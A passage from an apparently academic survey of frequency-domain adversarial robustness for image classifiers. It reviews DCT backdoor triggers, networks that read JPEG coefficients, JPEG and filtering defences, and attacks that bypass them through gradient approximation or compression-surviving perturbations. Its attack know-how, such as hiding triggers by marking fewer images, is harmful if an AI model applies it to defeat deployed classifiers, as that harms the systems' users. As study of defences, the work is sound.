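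Adding fixed amounts to an image's frequency coefficients also adds a fixed pattern to its pixels, but working with frequencies helps the attacker choose a pattern that people overlook. Adding 20 to one coefficient of an 8×8 block changes no pixel by more than about 5, and repeating this in every block spreads the trigger over the whole picture, leaving no isolated patch to find. Ortega Caro and colleagues added faint class-specific patterns to CIFAR-10 images and showed that convolutional networks readily learn such signals at low, middle or high frequencies. They marked every training image, whereas a backdoor has to work when only a fraction are marked.

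Frequency coefficients can also help a defender who holds the training data. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 images with the attacker's label contain the trigger, which adds 20 to one coefficient. In clean images, that coefficient averages zero with a standard deviation of 10. The trigger raises its average over the 5,000 images to 2, while chance alone would typically move it by only 10/√5,000, or 0.14. Averaging pixels would miss the trigger, because no pixel's average moves by more than about 0.5, and chance moves each average by about 0.85 if pixel values have a standard deviation of 60. The attacker can respond by marking fewer images. With 50 instead of 500, the coefficient's average shifts by only 0.2, which is hard to tell from chance, but the network also has fewer examples to learn the trigger from.

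## Classifiers that read frequency coefficients instead of pixels

A JPEG file already stores DCT coefficients, so a network that reads them directly can skip much of the decoding. Engineers built the first such networks for speed, and researchers later asked whether they were harder to fool. Rewriting a trained pixel classifier to take coefficients leaves it exactly as vulnerable as before, so any difference must come from training. The direct test is to train one network on pixels and another on coefficients from the same images, then attack both under the same limits.

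### Building the network

*Learning in the Frequency Domain* (2020) describes a typical design. The system applies JPEG's colour conversion and block DCT, then groups the coefficients by channel and frequency. Each group forms a small image with one value per block. With 64 frequencies in each of three channels, the network receives 192 of these images, each an eighth of the original's width and height, so the total number of values stays the same.

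Sorting the coefficients this way keeps the blocks in their original positions, so a convolutional filter can still compare neighbouring parts of the scene, though each part is now a block instead of a pixel.

A network that reads frequency coefficients doesn't need the initial layers that convolutional networks normally use to shrink the picture. The frequency version of ResNet-50 skips the input layer and feeds the coefficients into the first residual block, which the designers widened to accept 192 channels. Its input measures 56×56×192, so it can take a picture 448 pixels wide, twice the usual width.

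The block DCT is a convolution. *CNNs for JPEGs* (2020) treats the coefficients as the output of a convolution layer whose weights are fixed to the DCT waves. The layer has 192 filters, each 8 pixels wide, and moves them 8 pixels at a time (a stride of 8), so it covers each block once. A network that takes frequency coefficients as input is therefore equivalent to a pixel network whose first layer is never trained.

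### Attacks with a pixel budget

Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*. They replaced the early layers of four convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18, EfficientNet and DenseNet) with the DCT layer. They trained the original and modified versions on CIFAR-10, ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes) and Flower102 (photographs of 102 kinds of flower). On ordinary test images, the accuracy of the two versions of each network differed by less than three percentage points.

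They then ran 100 steps of PGD against each network, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.003 and 0.01 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the robust accuracy at 0.01.

| Network | ImageNette, pixels | ImageNette, frequencies | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, frequencies | Flower102, pixels | Flower102, frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11 | 21.0% | 33.8% | 27.8% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 24.5% |
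| ResNet-18 | 14.4% | 31.4% | 24.1% | 26.4% | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| EfficientNet | 2.8% | 21.6% | 0.2% | 8.6% | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| DenseNet | 25.6% | 28.2% | 0.8% | 18.5% | 14.8% | 32.6% |

The frequency version did better in all twelve comparisons at both attack budgets, by 13 points on average at the larger one. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the attacker has the same pixel budget against both networks. The size of the gain is much less certain. It ranges from 2.3 to 24.5 points, and Liao and colleagues report one figure per network, so the effect of a different random start is unknown. The ImageNette figures in this table are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test images. If so, sampling error alone would be about two points, enough to account for DenseNet's gain on that dataset.

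The budgets are also small. The larger one, 0.01, is about a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). The smaller one, 0.003, is less than one grey level, so any two different images with whole-number pixel values differ by more than that. Even so, the attack at 0.01 made every frequency network misclassify more than half of the test images.

The networks were weak by current standards. They classified about 78% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the ordinary ResNets in earlier sections reached about 95%. Liao and colleagues also enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 96 pixels across, so each 8×8 block covers less than 3×3 of the original pixels. An enlarged picture has little real content at the highest frequencies, so these results are hard to compare with others on CIFAR-10.

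PGD was the only white-box attack they used, and they started it from the original image without random restarts. AutoAttack would probably lower the figures for both versions, perhaps by different amounts. The results show no obvious sign of gradient masking, though. The frequency ResNet-18 kept 31.4% accuracy against the white-box attack at 0.01, but 72.2% against an attack computed on VGG-11 with ten times the budget. If its gradients were masked, the VGG-11 attack might well have lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did.

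Liao and colleagues also trained both versions of ResNet-18 on ImageNette adversarially, with a budget of 0.03.

| ResNet-18 on ImageNette | No attack | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels, ordinary training | 80.2% | 57.6% | 14.4% | not reported |
| Frequencies, ordinary training | 80.8% | 67.2% | 31.4% | not reported |
| Pixels, adversarial training | 76.2% | 72.2% | 63.4% | 32.0% |
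| Frequencies, adversarial training | 76.2% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 38.0% |

At an attack budget of 0.01, reading frequencies raised the ordinary network's robust accuracy by 17 points, while adversarial training raised it by 49. When both versions were adversarially trained, the advantage of frequency input was 2 points at 0.01 and 6 points at 0.03, on one dataset and one design. Frequency input may make an adversarially trained network more robust, but it does not replace adversarial training.

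### What the coefficient budget allows

The same paper reports attacks that change the coefficients directly, each by at most ε_f. At ε_f = 0.003, the frequency ResNet-18 kept 5.6% accuracy on ImageNette and the pixel version kept 0%. At 0.01, both fell to 0%. Across all the designs and datasets, the frequency version did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons at 0.003 and tied at zero in the other. The highest accuracy was 49.5%, for the frequency DenseNet on Flower102. At 0.01, no network kept more than 5.6%.

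These attacks limit the change to each coefficient rather than to each pixel, so they can't be compared directly with pixel attacks that have the same numerical limit, although they look far more powerful. Liao and colleagues state that ε_f = 0.003 allows a pixel to change by up to 0.122, or 31 grey levels. The basis accounts for only part of this. As calculated earlier, changing all 64 coefficients of a block by the same amount can move one pixel by 6.98 times that amount, or 0.021 when each coefficient changes by 0.003. The reported figure is 5.8 times larger.

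The reason is probably that ε_f is a fraction of the range of coefficient values, since they describe the budget as 0.003 "of the frequency range". A range of 5.8 would reproduce the 0.122, and elsewhere in the paper they count coefficients between −3 and 3, a range of 6. On this reading, each coefficient can change by about 0.0175.

The overall size of the perturbation follows from Parseval's identity. If every coefficient changes by 0.0175, the root-mean-square change per pixel is also 0.0175.

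| Stated budget | Largest root-mean-square change per pixel, in grey levels |
| --- | --- |
| Pixels, 0.003 | 0.8 |
| Pixels, 0.01 | 2.6 |
| Coefficients, 0.003 (if scaled by a range of 5.8) | 4.5 |
| Coefficients, 0.01 (if scaled by a range of 5.8) | 14.9 |

The smallest coefficient attack was therefore probably stronger than the largest pixel attack. Consistent with this, the pixel ResNet-18 kept 14.4% accuracy under the pixel attack at 0.01 but 0% under the coefficient attack at 0.003. If there had been no extra scaling, the coefficient attack would have done more damage with a perturbation less than a third as long. To first order, that would require a gradient far more spread out over frequencies than over pixels.

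When the coefficient attacks were allowed a change of 0.003, the frequency versions still had a small advantage. At 0.01, the allowed change was so large that nearly every network failed. These results therefore do not show that frequency networks are especially vulnerable to changes in the coefficients they read. Liao and colleagues note that the perturbations leave a visible repeating pattern and are easy to detect from the coefficient values.

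### Attacks computed on another network

If frequency networks learn different features from pixel networks, a perturbation computed on one kind might fail against the other. Liao and colleagues tested this on ImageNette by running PGD on a pixel VGG-11 and on its frequency version, then trying the resulting images on the other networks. They used budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Even the smallest is 25 grey levels, which a person would easily see.

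| Target | From pixel VGG-11, ε = 0.1 | From pixel VGG-11, ε = 0.3 | From frequency VGG-11, ε = 0.1 | From frequency VGG-11, ε = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, pixels | 52.2% | 16.0% | 69.2% | 14.6% |
| ResNet-18, frequencies | 72.2% | 31.2% | 73.8% | 38.2% |
| EfficientNet, pixels | 63.6% | 16.8% | 72.8% | 41.2% |
| EfficientNet, frequencies | 65.8% | 19.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| DenseNet, pixels | 60.8% | 11.8% | 68.6% | 17.4% |
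| DenseNet, frequencies | 72.8% | 40.8% | 72.0% | 58.4% |

The frequency version usually stayed more accurate under attack, whichever network was used to compute the attack. The paper reports this for every frequency network except the one used to compute the attack, but EfficientNet is another exception at ε = 0.1, where the pixel version kept 72.8% accuracy and the frequency version 64.6%. Attacks computed on the frequency version of VGG-11 transferred better to the pixel version (leaving 61% accuracy at ε = 0.1) than attacks in the other direction (73.8%).

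Liao and colleagues suggest that attacks on pixel networks transfer poorly to frequency networks because the pixel and frequency bases are nearly orthogonal. No single wave in a block looks much like a single pixel, but a change of basis alone cannot stop a perturbation from reaching the network.

Their own results also count against this explanation. At ε = 0.2 and 0.3, attacks computed on the frequency VGG-11 did less damage to the frequency ResNet-18, EfficientNet and DenseNet than attacks computed on the pixel VGG-11 did. If the basis were the obstacle, the attacks computed on the frequency network should have done more damage.

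The paper concludes that an attacker without access to a frequency network would have to guess its architecture to fool it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from attacks computed on one frequency network with plain PGD. An attacker could also compute the perturbation on several frequency networks at once, or use momentum and random resizing.

### Where the gain comes from

Compared with the originals, frequency networks have fewer layers, wider filters at the start, fixed first-layer weights, and a separate channel for each frequency. Liao and colleagues separated the effects of some of these differences with a control network. It has the same architecture as the frequency ResNet-18, including a first layer of 192 filters of 8×8 pixels with a stride of 8, but it learns that layer's weights. They then combined the two first layers, either by blending the weights of every filter or by replacing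 a few learned filters with DCT filters.

| First layer of the ResNet-18 | No attack | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original early layers | 80.2% | 57.6% | 14.4% |
| Learned 8×8 filters | 79.6% | 47.2% | 5.8% |
| Blend of ¼ DCT and ¾ learned weights | 78.8% | 60.0% | 21.2% |
| Learned, with the 48 highest frequencies replaced by DCT filters | not reported | 54.4% | 10.1% |
| Learned, with the 3 lowest frequencies replaced by DCT filters | 79.4% | 65.8% | 26.4% |
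| Learned, with the 48 lowest frequencies replaced by DCT filters | 78.6% | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| All DCT filters | 80.8% | 67.2% | 31.2% |

The control network uses learned 8×8 filters and has just as few layers, yet it is less robust than the original ResNet-18, so neither removing layers nor widening the filters is enough to explain the gain. Wider filters were a plausible cause because Caro and colleagues had linked short filters to a reliance on high frequencies.

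Replacing the 48 lowest-frequency filters raised accuracy at ε = 0.01 by 25 points, while replacing the 48 highest raised it by only 4. This suggests that fixing the weights is not the main reason for the improvement, since it should then matter little which filters are fixed. Fixing them may still help by leaving the network less freedom to pick up fragile patterns. A first layer of fixed random filters, scaled to preserve length like the DCT, would test more directly how much fixing the weights helps.

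The three lowest-frequency filters alone provided about four-fifths of the improvement at ε = 0.01. Each computes the average of one colour channel over a block, multiplied by 8. With pixels between 0 and 1, this constant coefficient ranges from 0 to 8, and a pixel budget of 0.01 can move it by at most 0.08. The same budget can move the highest-frequency coefficient by about 0.066, but in a photograph that coefficient is often close to zero. The attacker can therefore make large relative changes to a block's fine detail but can barely alter its average colour.

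A learned layer could compute the same averages, since they are only one possible choice of weights, but training from random weights evidently didn't lead the control network to rely on them as much. Liao and colleagues also tested both networks with only the constant coefficients, which turns each picture into a mosaic of 32×32 flat squares. The frequency network classified 54.6% of the mosaics correctly and the control network 49.0%. When they removed only the constant coefficients, the frequency network scored 25.8% and the control 42.9%. The frequency network therefore depends more on average colours and less on detail within blocks than the control does. The paper gives corresponding figures for attacked images, but they conflict with its other results. It lists 47.2% for the frequency network at ε = 0.01, where the experiment above gives 31.2%.

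Liao and colleagues compared each layer's output for a clean image with its output for the attacked copy, using the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction. The two outputs become less similar from layer to layer in both networks, so the DCT layer does not simply block the perturbation. At the last layer, the cosine was 0.89 in the frequency network and 0.63 in the control. They infer that training with the fixed first layer produces later layers that amplify the perturbation less.

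Low-frequency emphasis is therefore the best-supported explanation, but it may not apply beyond these networks. When Shao and colleagues trained networks to favour low frequencies directly, robustness improved only modestly at best. However, the two studies test different frequencies. Averages over 32 blocks can represent up to 16 cycles across the picture, while the low band in the later study stops at 3.5. Shao and colleagues raise a similar problem with earlier experiments that used blur, which reduces fine detail gradually and can leave much of the middle band in place. Block averaging is also a kind of blur, so the useful information might lie in the middle frequencies it preserves.

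### Other comparisons

Chaudhury and Yamasaki (2021) report more favourable results in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Learning in the Frequency Domain*. On several datasets, convolutional networks trained on DCT coefficients withstood many kinds of adversarial noise significantly better than networks trained on colour or greyscale pixels. Their 2024 paper, *Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Models Learned in the Frequency Domain*, reports the same advantage for small adversarial changes to the pixels and for common spatial transformations of the image. That paper measures the noise in pixels for both kinds of network, so its comparison avoids the mismatch in budgets described above.

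They attribute the result to frequency input separating the frequencies that carry meaning from those that carry adversarial noise, which lets the network rely less on the latter. In 2021 they argued that frequency input does this, but in 2024 they said only that it may. The block DCT does separate frequencies, but that helps only if the useful and harmful frequencies differ. The band-limited attacks described earlier also succeed at low frequencies, where much of a photograph's content lies. The 2021 paper also says that the transform itself weakens attacks, which cannot be right for an orthonormal DCT without rounding. Networks that do round, such as those with a trainable JPEG layer in *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024), are a separate case because they discard information.

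*Order-Regularized Fourier Features for Spectral Bias and Adversarial Robustness* (Westerbeek, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, found no clear advantage in reading frequency coefficients. Westerbeek trained linear classifiers on the amplitudes of each image's Fourier coefficients and compared them with a linear classifier on pixels, a small fully connected network and a small convolutional network. One version of the frequency classifier received every frequency from the start, while the other began with only the lowest frequencies and gained higher ones during training.

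| Classifier | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, pixels | 92.8% | 39.3% |
| Linear, all Fourier amplitudes | 84.0% | 35.5% |
| Linear, Fourier amplitudes from low to high | 83.3% | 42.2% |
| Fully connected, pixels | 98.1% | 49.2% |
| Convolutional, pixels | 98.9% | 69.1% |

Under a ten-step PGD attack on MNIST with ε = 0.05, the convolutional network kept 90.6% accuracy, the fully connected network 40.8% and the low-to-high Fourier classifier 6.2%. On CIFAR-10, every classifier's accuracy fell almost to zero.

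These figures are weak evidence about the effect of changing the basis. The attack changed pixels for the pixel classifiers but amplitudes for the Fourier ones, so the same ε limits different quantities. According to the thesis, the Fourier results should not be read as robustness to pixel changes. The Fourier amplitudes of a real-valued image come in equal pairs, so an attack that changes each amplitude separately can produce a set that no image has. The Fourier classifiers also receive no phases, and each result comes from a single training run.

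The thesis is more useful as a small test of low-frequency emphasis. On CIFAR-10, the low-to-high schedule made the linear classifier rely less on fine detail, reducing its average weight on the highest frequency band from 0.0182 to 0.0101, but the classifier still failed almost completely under attack.

### Transformers and compressed files

Vision transformers need fewer changes than convolutional networks to take JPEG coefficients as input. In *RGB no more*, Park and Johnson (2022) trained a small transformer on these coefficients up to 39.2% faster than its pixel counterpart and ran it up to 17.9% faster, with no loss of accuracy. In an ordinary transformer with patches of 8×8 pixels, the patch-embedding layer has the same form as the learned first layer in Liao and colleagues' control network. That network was the easiest of their ResNet-18 variants to attack. Fixing some of the embedding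 weights to the DCT might make a transformer harder to attack, as it did for the ResNet-18, but the later layers of the two designs differ so much that the result may well not carry over.

In *Transformers from Compressed Representations*, Leon Alcazar, Soldan and colleagues (2025) skip decoding altogether. Their transformer reads the bytes of a compressed file, grouped roughly by image block. The aim is again efficiency. Most of their experiments are on sound, and their only image dataset is MNIST.

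Reading bytes involves more than a change of basis, because JPEG packs its rounded coefficients into codes of varying length. One byte can hold parts of two codes, and a small change to the picture can alter many bytes. Leon Alcazar and colleagues found that two MP3 files of the same recording, saved at different qualities, differed in about 90% of their bytes. An attacker who supplies pixels has no useful gradient through such an encoder, so the network could look robust only because of gradient masking. A convincing test would need query attacks or a smooth approximation of the encoder, as well as attacks that edit the file directly. Few studies appear to have examined the adversarial robustness of transformers that read JPEG coefficients or bytes.

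## Defences that remove or coarsen frequency information

A defender who already has a pixel classifier can clean each image before classifying it. Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, while attacks on ordinary networks often spread over the whole spectrum, so working on frequency coefficients may help separate the two. The defender can delete some coefficients, round them coarsely or replace them with more typical values. Each method removes part of the picture along with part of the perturbation. A fair test therefore measures the accuracy lost on ordinary images and allows attacks that target the cleaning step and the classifier together.

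### What JPEG discards

Researchers have studied JPEG more than any other cleaning step, partly because almost every computer can already run it. The encoder separates brightness from colour, then usually lowers the resolution of the colour channels because, as Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) explain in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, people notice detail in brightness more than in colour. It then applies the block DCT, rounds the coefficients and compresses them without further loss.

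The decoder reverses these operations. If a coefficient was X and its step is q, the decoder reads it back as

X̂ = q · round(X / q)

Apart from small rounding errors in the pixels, all the loss comes from shrinking the colour channels and rounding the coefficients.

A table lists the step sizes, one for each of the 64 frequencies. The example table for brightness in the JPEG standard has a step of 16 for the constant coefficient and 99 for the highest frequency. The smallest step, 10, is at a low frequency and the largest, 121, at a high one. Common software uses this table at quality 50 and scales it for other settings. Quality 75 halves the steps, and quality 10 multiplies them by five, up to a maximum of 255.

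### One block at quality 50

Suppose every coefficient of a brightness block is an exact multiple of its quantisation step, as is nearly true of a picture already saved as a JPEG at quality 50. Saving the block again with the same steps changes nothing, and a perturbation added before that save survives only if it moves some coefficient by more than half its step.

If the attacker brightens every pixel by 4 grey levels, the constant coefficient rises by 64 × 4/8 = 32. This is exactly two quantisation steps of 16, so quantisation preserves the perturbation.

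Now suppose the attacker again changes each pixel by 4, but chooses the signs to match the highest-frequency wave, which gives a checkerboard. Along one side of the block, the absolute values of that wave add up to

cos(π/16) + cos(3π/16) + cos(5π/16) + cos(7π/16) = 2.563

The two-dimensional wave is the product of two such waves, so its coefficient changes by 4 × 2.563² = 26.3. This is less than 49.5, half of the coefficient's step, so the encoder stores the same number as before. The checkerboard also changes 15 other coefficients by at most 9.2 each, but rounding removes these changes too, so none of the perturbation remains.

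At 8 grey levels, the same checkerboard changes the coefficient by 52.6. This is just over half a step, so the encoder rounds it up to a full step.

| Perturbation | Change to the main coefficient | Step | Change after decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every pixel raised by 4 | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| Checkerboard of ±4 | 26.3 | 99 | 0 |
| Checkerboard of ±8 | 52.6 | 99 | 99 |

In the last case, compression strengthens the attack. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation grows from 64 to 99, and the pixels in the middle of the block change by about 24 grey levels instead of 8.

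In most images, the coefficients lie between multiples of their rounding steps. Suppose a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of its step q, and the attacker raises it by c, where c is less than q. With probability c/q, the coefficient crosses a rounding boundary and its decoded value rises by q. Otherwise, the decoded value stays the same. The average change after decoding is therefore (c/q) × q = c, so rounding makes the perturbation noisier but does not weaken it on average.

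A large quantisation step therefore erases a perturbation only if the coefficient starts near a multiple of the step. High-frequency coefficients in photographs usually do, because most are close to zero, which is a multiple of every step. Low-frequency coefficients vary over many steps, so much more of a low-frequency perturbation survives.

### Early tests with attackers who ignored the defence

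Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, with the one-step sign method and then saved the attacked images as JPGs at quality 75. The network classified 58% of unattacked images correctly.

| Change to each pixel, in grey levels | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
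| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

The step sizes roughly explain this decline. If the signs of the perturbation were random, a typical coefficient would change by about as much as each pixel. At quality 75, a change of 1 is less than half of every step, while a change of 10 is more than half the step for about a third of the coefficients, all towards the low-frequency end.

Dziugaite and colleagues also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked as well as JPEG. They took the change that JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled its values among the pixels and added the result to the attacked image. At a perturbation of 1, this lowered accuracy from 23% to 7%, whereas JPEG raised it to 48%. The improvement therefore depends on where JPEG makes its changes. Even so, they concluded that JPEG could not guard against attacks by itself.

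Das and colleagues were more optimistic. They retrained a network on JPEG images, once at each of nine quality settings from 100 down to 20, to produce nine versions. To classify an image, they compressed it at the same nine settings, ran every copy through every version and took the most common of the 81 predictions.

| Images and attack | Original network | 81 votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 82.9% | 83.2% |
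| CIFAR-10, one-step attack (5 grey levels) | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
| Traffic signs, no attack | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, one-step attack (20 grey levels) | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so its images lie just across the decision boundary and a slight disturbance can move them back. On CIFAR-10, most of the recovery came from saving the images as JPEGs at quality 100, where rounding has very little effect. Das and colleagues suggest that DeepFool mainly changed the colour channels, whose resolution JPEG lowered at every quality setting.

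In these tests, the attacker computed each perturbation on the original network without any compression. The researchers also attacked the retrained versions one at a time, but not the vote as a whole. When one version was attacked, most of the others kept their accuracy.

*Feature Distillation* then replaced JPEG's quantisation table with one designed for neural networks. An attack that changes each pixel by at most ε can change a DCT coefficient by at most 8ε, so the defence sets the quantisation step above 16ε to keep every possible change below half a step. For one-step attacks with ε between about 1.3 and 3.8 grey levels, the step size at which the defence recovered every image was close to 16ε.

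The rule requires coarse rounding at the perturbation budgets researchers normally use. For ε = 8, the step for the constant coefficient must exceed 128, which would round each block's average brightness to a multiple of 16 grey levels. *Feature Distillation* instead uses a step of 20 for the 15 frequencies that vary most in photographs and 30 for the rest. By its own rule, these steps are sure to erase perturbations only up to ε = 1.25 at those 15 frequencies and 1.9 at the others.

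The rule also requires the coefficients to start at rounding centres, so the paper tests two versions of the defence. One rounds the image once, after the attack. The other also rounds it beforehand, for example in the camera, so that every coefficient is at a rounding centre when the attack begins. Across six kinds of attack on 100 ImageNet images, average accuracy was 3.5% with no defence, 56% with one rounding and 91% with two. Accuracy on unattacked images fell only from 69.5% to 68.5%. The 91% applies only when the defender controls how the image is first saved, because an attacker who submits their own file avoids the first rounding.

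Ordinary JPEG scored 21% in this comparison, but at quality 90, chosen to lower accuracy on unattacked images by no more than one point. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Gao, 2021) compared *Feature Distillation* with JPEG at quality 75 on another ImageNet network. Against an iterative attack with a budget of 4 grey levels, *Feature Distillation* kept 53.3% accuracy and JPEG 50.0%. Against a one-step attack with a budget of 8, *Feature Distillation* kept 21.4% and JPEG 21.1%. Both defences lowered accuracy on unattacked images by five or six points, so most of the new table's apparent advantage disappeared.

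### Low-pass filters

A low-pass filter removes or weakens high frequencies without rounding. It is linear, so a perturbation δ becomes Hδ, where H is the matrix that applies the filter. The attacker can treat the filter as an extra first layer of the network and compute exact gradients through it.

In *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018) used a filter as a defence, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3×3 square around it. The filter reduces a checkerboard to a ninth of its strength but barely changes broad shading. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, by changing each pixel by at most 4 grey levels, aiming to make it output a particular wrong label.

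| Losses used to compute the attack | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered image only | 95.4% | 3.2% |
| Filtered and unfiltered images | 98.4% | 99.9% |

An attack computed only for the filter nearly always failed when the filter was absent, because the perturbation relied on being blurred. Using the sum of the losses with and without the filter fixed this with no measurable drawback. Hiding whether the filter is in use therefore gives little protection.

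A sharper filter can set the highest-frequency coefficients to exactly zero, which blocks all perturbations at those frequencies. The attacker can still use the remaining coefficients, and low-frequency attacks fool ordinary networks with only slightly larger perturbations. The filter also removes detail that the network uses, which reduces accuracy far more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

### Attacking through the rounding

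Rounding makes attacks harder because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and this gradient masking can make a weak system look robust.

The usual remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018 in *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*. The attacker compresses the image exactly as the defence does and computes the classifier's loss, but replaces the compression with a smooth function when working backwards to find the gradient. The simplest choice is the identity function, which leaves the image unchanged.

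In the earlier example of a coefficient of 35 with a step of 16, the decoded value doesn't change until the coefficient passes 40. If a larger decoded value would raise the loss, the substitute gradient keeps pushing the coefficient upwards until it crosses that boundary.

Another option is to replace round(x) with round(x) + (x − round(x))³. The slope of this curve is 0.75 halfway between integers, where a small change can alter the rounded value, but zero at integers. An attack that starts from an image already saved with the same quantisation table therefore gets almost no gradient from it at first, so the choice of substitute can determine whether a defence appears to work.

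*Feature Distillation* tested the version of its defence that rounds once against 100 iterations of BPDA. Zhang and Gao later ran the attack for 1,000 iterations. Without a defence, both networks classified 78% of unattacked images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

| Defence | Test | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under BPDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG, quality 75 | *Feature Distillation* | 74% | 0% |
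| JPEG, quality 20 | *Feature Distillation* | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | *Feature Distillation* | 61% | 45% |
| *Feature Distillation*, original steps | *Feature Distillation* | 77% | 10% |
| *Feature Distillation*, doubled steps | *Feature Distillation* | 76% | 42% |
| *Feature Distillation*, tripled steps | *Feature Distillation* | 74% | 60% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | Zhang and Gao | 74% | 1% |
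| *Feature Distillation* | Zhang and Gao | 73% | 2% |

With its original steps, *Feature Distillation* averaged 56% against attackers who ignored the defence but only 10% against one who took it into account. The two tests used different networks and attacks, so the gap only roughly indicates how much of the protection came from hiding the gradient.

Larger steps appeared to restore much of the protection. Part of that gain should be real, because larger steps erase more perturbations. But they also make the substitute gradient less accurate, and a hundred iterations may be too few to push enough coefficients across their boundaries. Zhang and Gao's 2% suggests that a longer attack would do more damage, although they used a different network and did not state which steps they tested. Neither paper gives the attack budget alongside these results, so the 60% is hard to compare with other defences.

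If larger pixel changes are allowed, an attacker may not need to account for JPEG's rounding. Addad and colleagues computed an attack without JPEG, changing each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, and then compressed the images.

| JPEG quality | Any wrong label | Chosen label | Some other error when aiming for a chosen label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 99.3% | 20.4% | 40.1% |
| 70 | 96.6% | 3.6% | 41.1% |
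| 50 | 84.8% | 0.2% | 33.1% |
| 20 | 43.4% | 0.0% | 24.1% |

Compression prevented the classifier from outputting the attacker's chosen label far more often than it prevented errors. A targeted attack has to move the image into the region the classifier assigns to one particular label, and the rounding in compression can easily push it out again, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds if the image ends up in the region of any wrong label.

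Addad and colleagues then included a smooth substitute for JPEG in the attack, blurring the brightness channel with a 3×3 filter and the colour channels with a 6×6 one. The results hardly changed, with targeted success at quality 50 rising only from 0.2% to 0.3%. A blur reproduces JPEG's loss of fine detail but doesn't show which coefficients are close to a rounding boundary. If the researchers had stopped there, they could have concluded that JPEG blocks targeted attacks, when their attack had used only a poor approximation of JPEG.

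### Putting the perturbation where it survives

An attacker who gets useful gradients through the rounding can learn to favour coefficients that JPEG preserves. *MetaCloak-JPEG* measured how much of each coefficient's size remains after saving at quality 50. The constant coefficient kept about 95% of its size, the other lowest frequencies kept 80 to 90%, and the highest kept only 15 to 20%.

The paper presents a method for protecting photographs of faces by adding perturbations that interfere with training a deepfake generator. Social networks compress uploaded photographs, so the perturbation has to survive compression at a quality unknown in advance. The method repeatedly applies JPEG at a randomly chosen quality, computes the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged, and updates the perturbation. The range of qualities starts near 95 and gradually extends down to 50.

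With a budget of 8 grey levels per pixel, the paper's survival score rose from about 35% to 91.3%. To compute the score, the researchers take the cosine of the angle between the perturbation before compression and the perturbation after it, multiply it by the ratio of their lengths, with the ratio capped at 1, and take the square root. The square root makes survival look higher, but the improvement is large even without it, from about 0.12 to 0.83.

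These measurements come from only four face images, and the researchers judged success by the generator's training loss, not a classifier's errors. The results support the argument that perturbations can be made to survive JPEG, but are weak evidence of how often they would fool a classifier. The idea also predates the paper, which claims to be the first to do this with gradients through compression. Shin and Song presented *JPEG-resistant adversarial images* at a workshop in 2017, and Shi and colleagues used DCT gradients to guide the rounding in 2021.

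### Several models at once

Some defenders combine several compression settings so that the attacker cannot tailor a perturbation to one of them. Zhang and Gao use five versions of a network: the original and four retrained on images compressed at different qualities, with random noise added. They also skip JPEG's colour conversion and use a new quantisation table, with a step of 16 for frequencies where photographs dominate and 50 for those where perturbations are relatively strong. The defence chooses the label with the highest average confidence over the five versions.

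This defence kept 60% accuracy under the same 1,000-iteration attack that reduced *Feature Distillation* to 2%, and it lost no accuracy on unattacked images. Zhang and Gao argue that an attacker would find it extremely difficult to approximate five different compression steps with one smooth function.

The attacker can do without a single function by computing a gradient through each version, using a substitute for its compression step, and adding the five gradients. Addad and colleagues had already attacked five ImageNet networks by adding their losses. Perturbations computed on one network never produced the chosen label on the other four, even with a budget of 16 grey levels. When the attack targeted all five, it produced the chosen label from the majority vote 83.0% of the time with a budget of 4, and 99.8% with 16.

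Those networks had no rounding step, so the result does not prove that Zhang and Gao's defence would fail. But it should be easier to find a perturbation that works on all of Zhang and Gao's versions, because they share one architecture and descend from the same trained weights, while the five networks came from several designs. Zhang and Gao also report that a network trained with their method kept at most 31% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4 grey levels. Much of the 60% is probably due to using an attack that did not follow all five gradients.

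Combining models can still make an attack harder. Addad and colleagues attacked the five networks without knowing whether they used the averaging filter. Targeted attacks with a budget of 4 succeeded 78.9% of the time when none of the networks used the filter, but 43.1% when all five did.

### Secret changes to the coefficients

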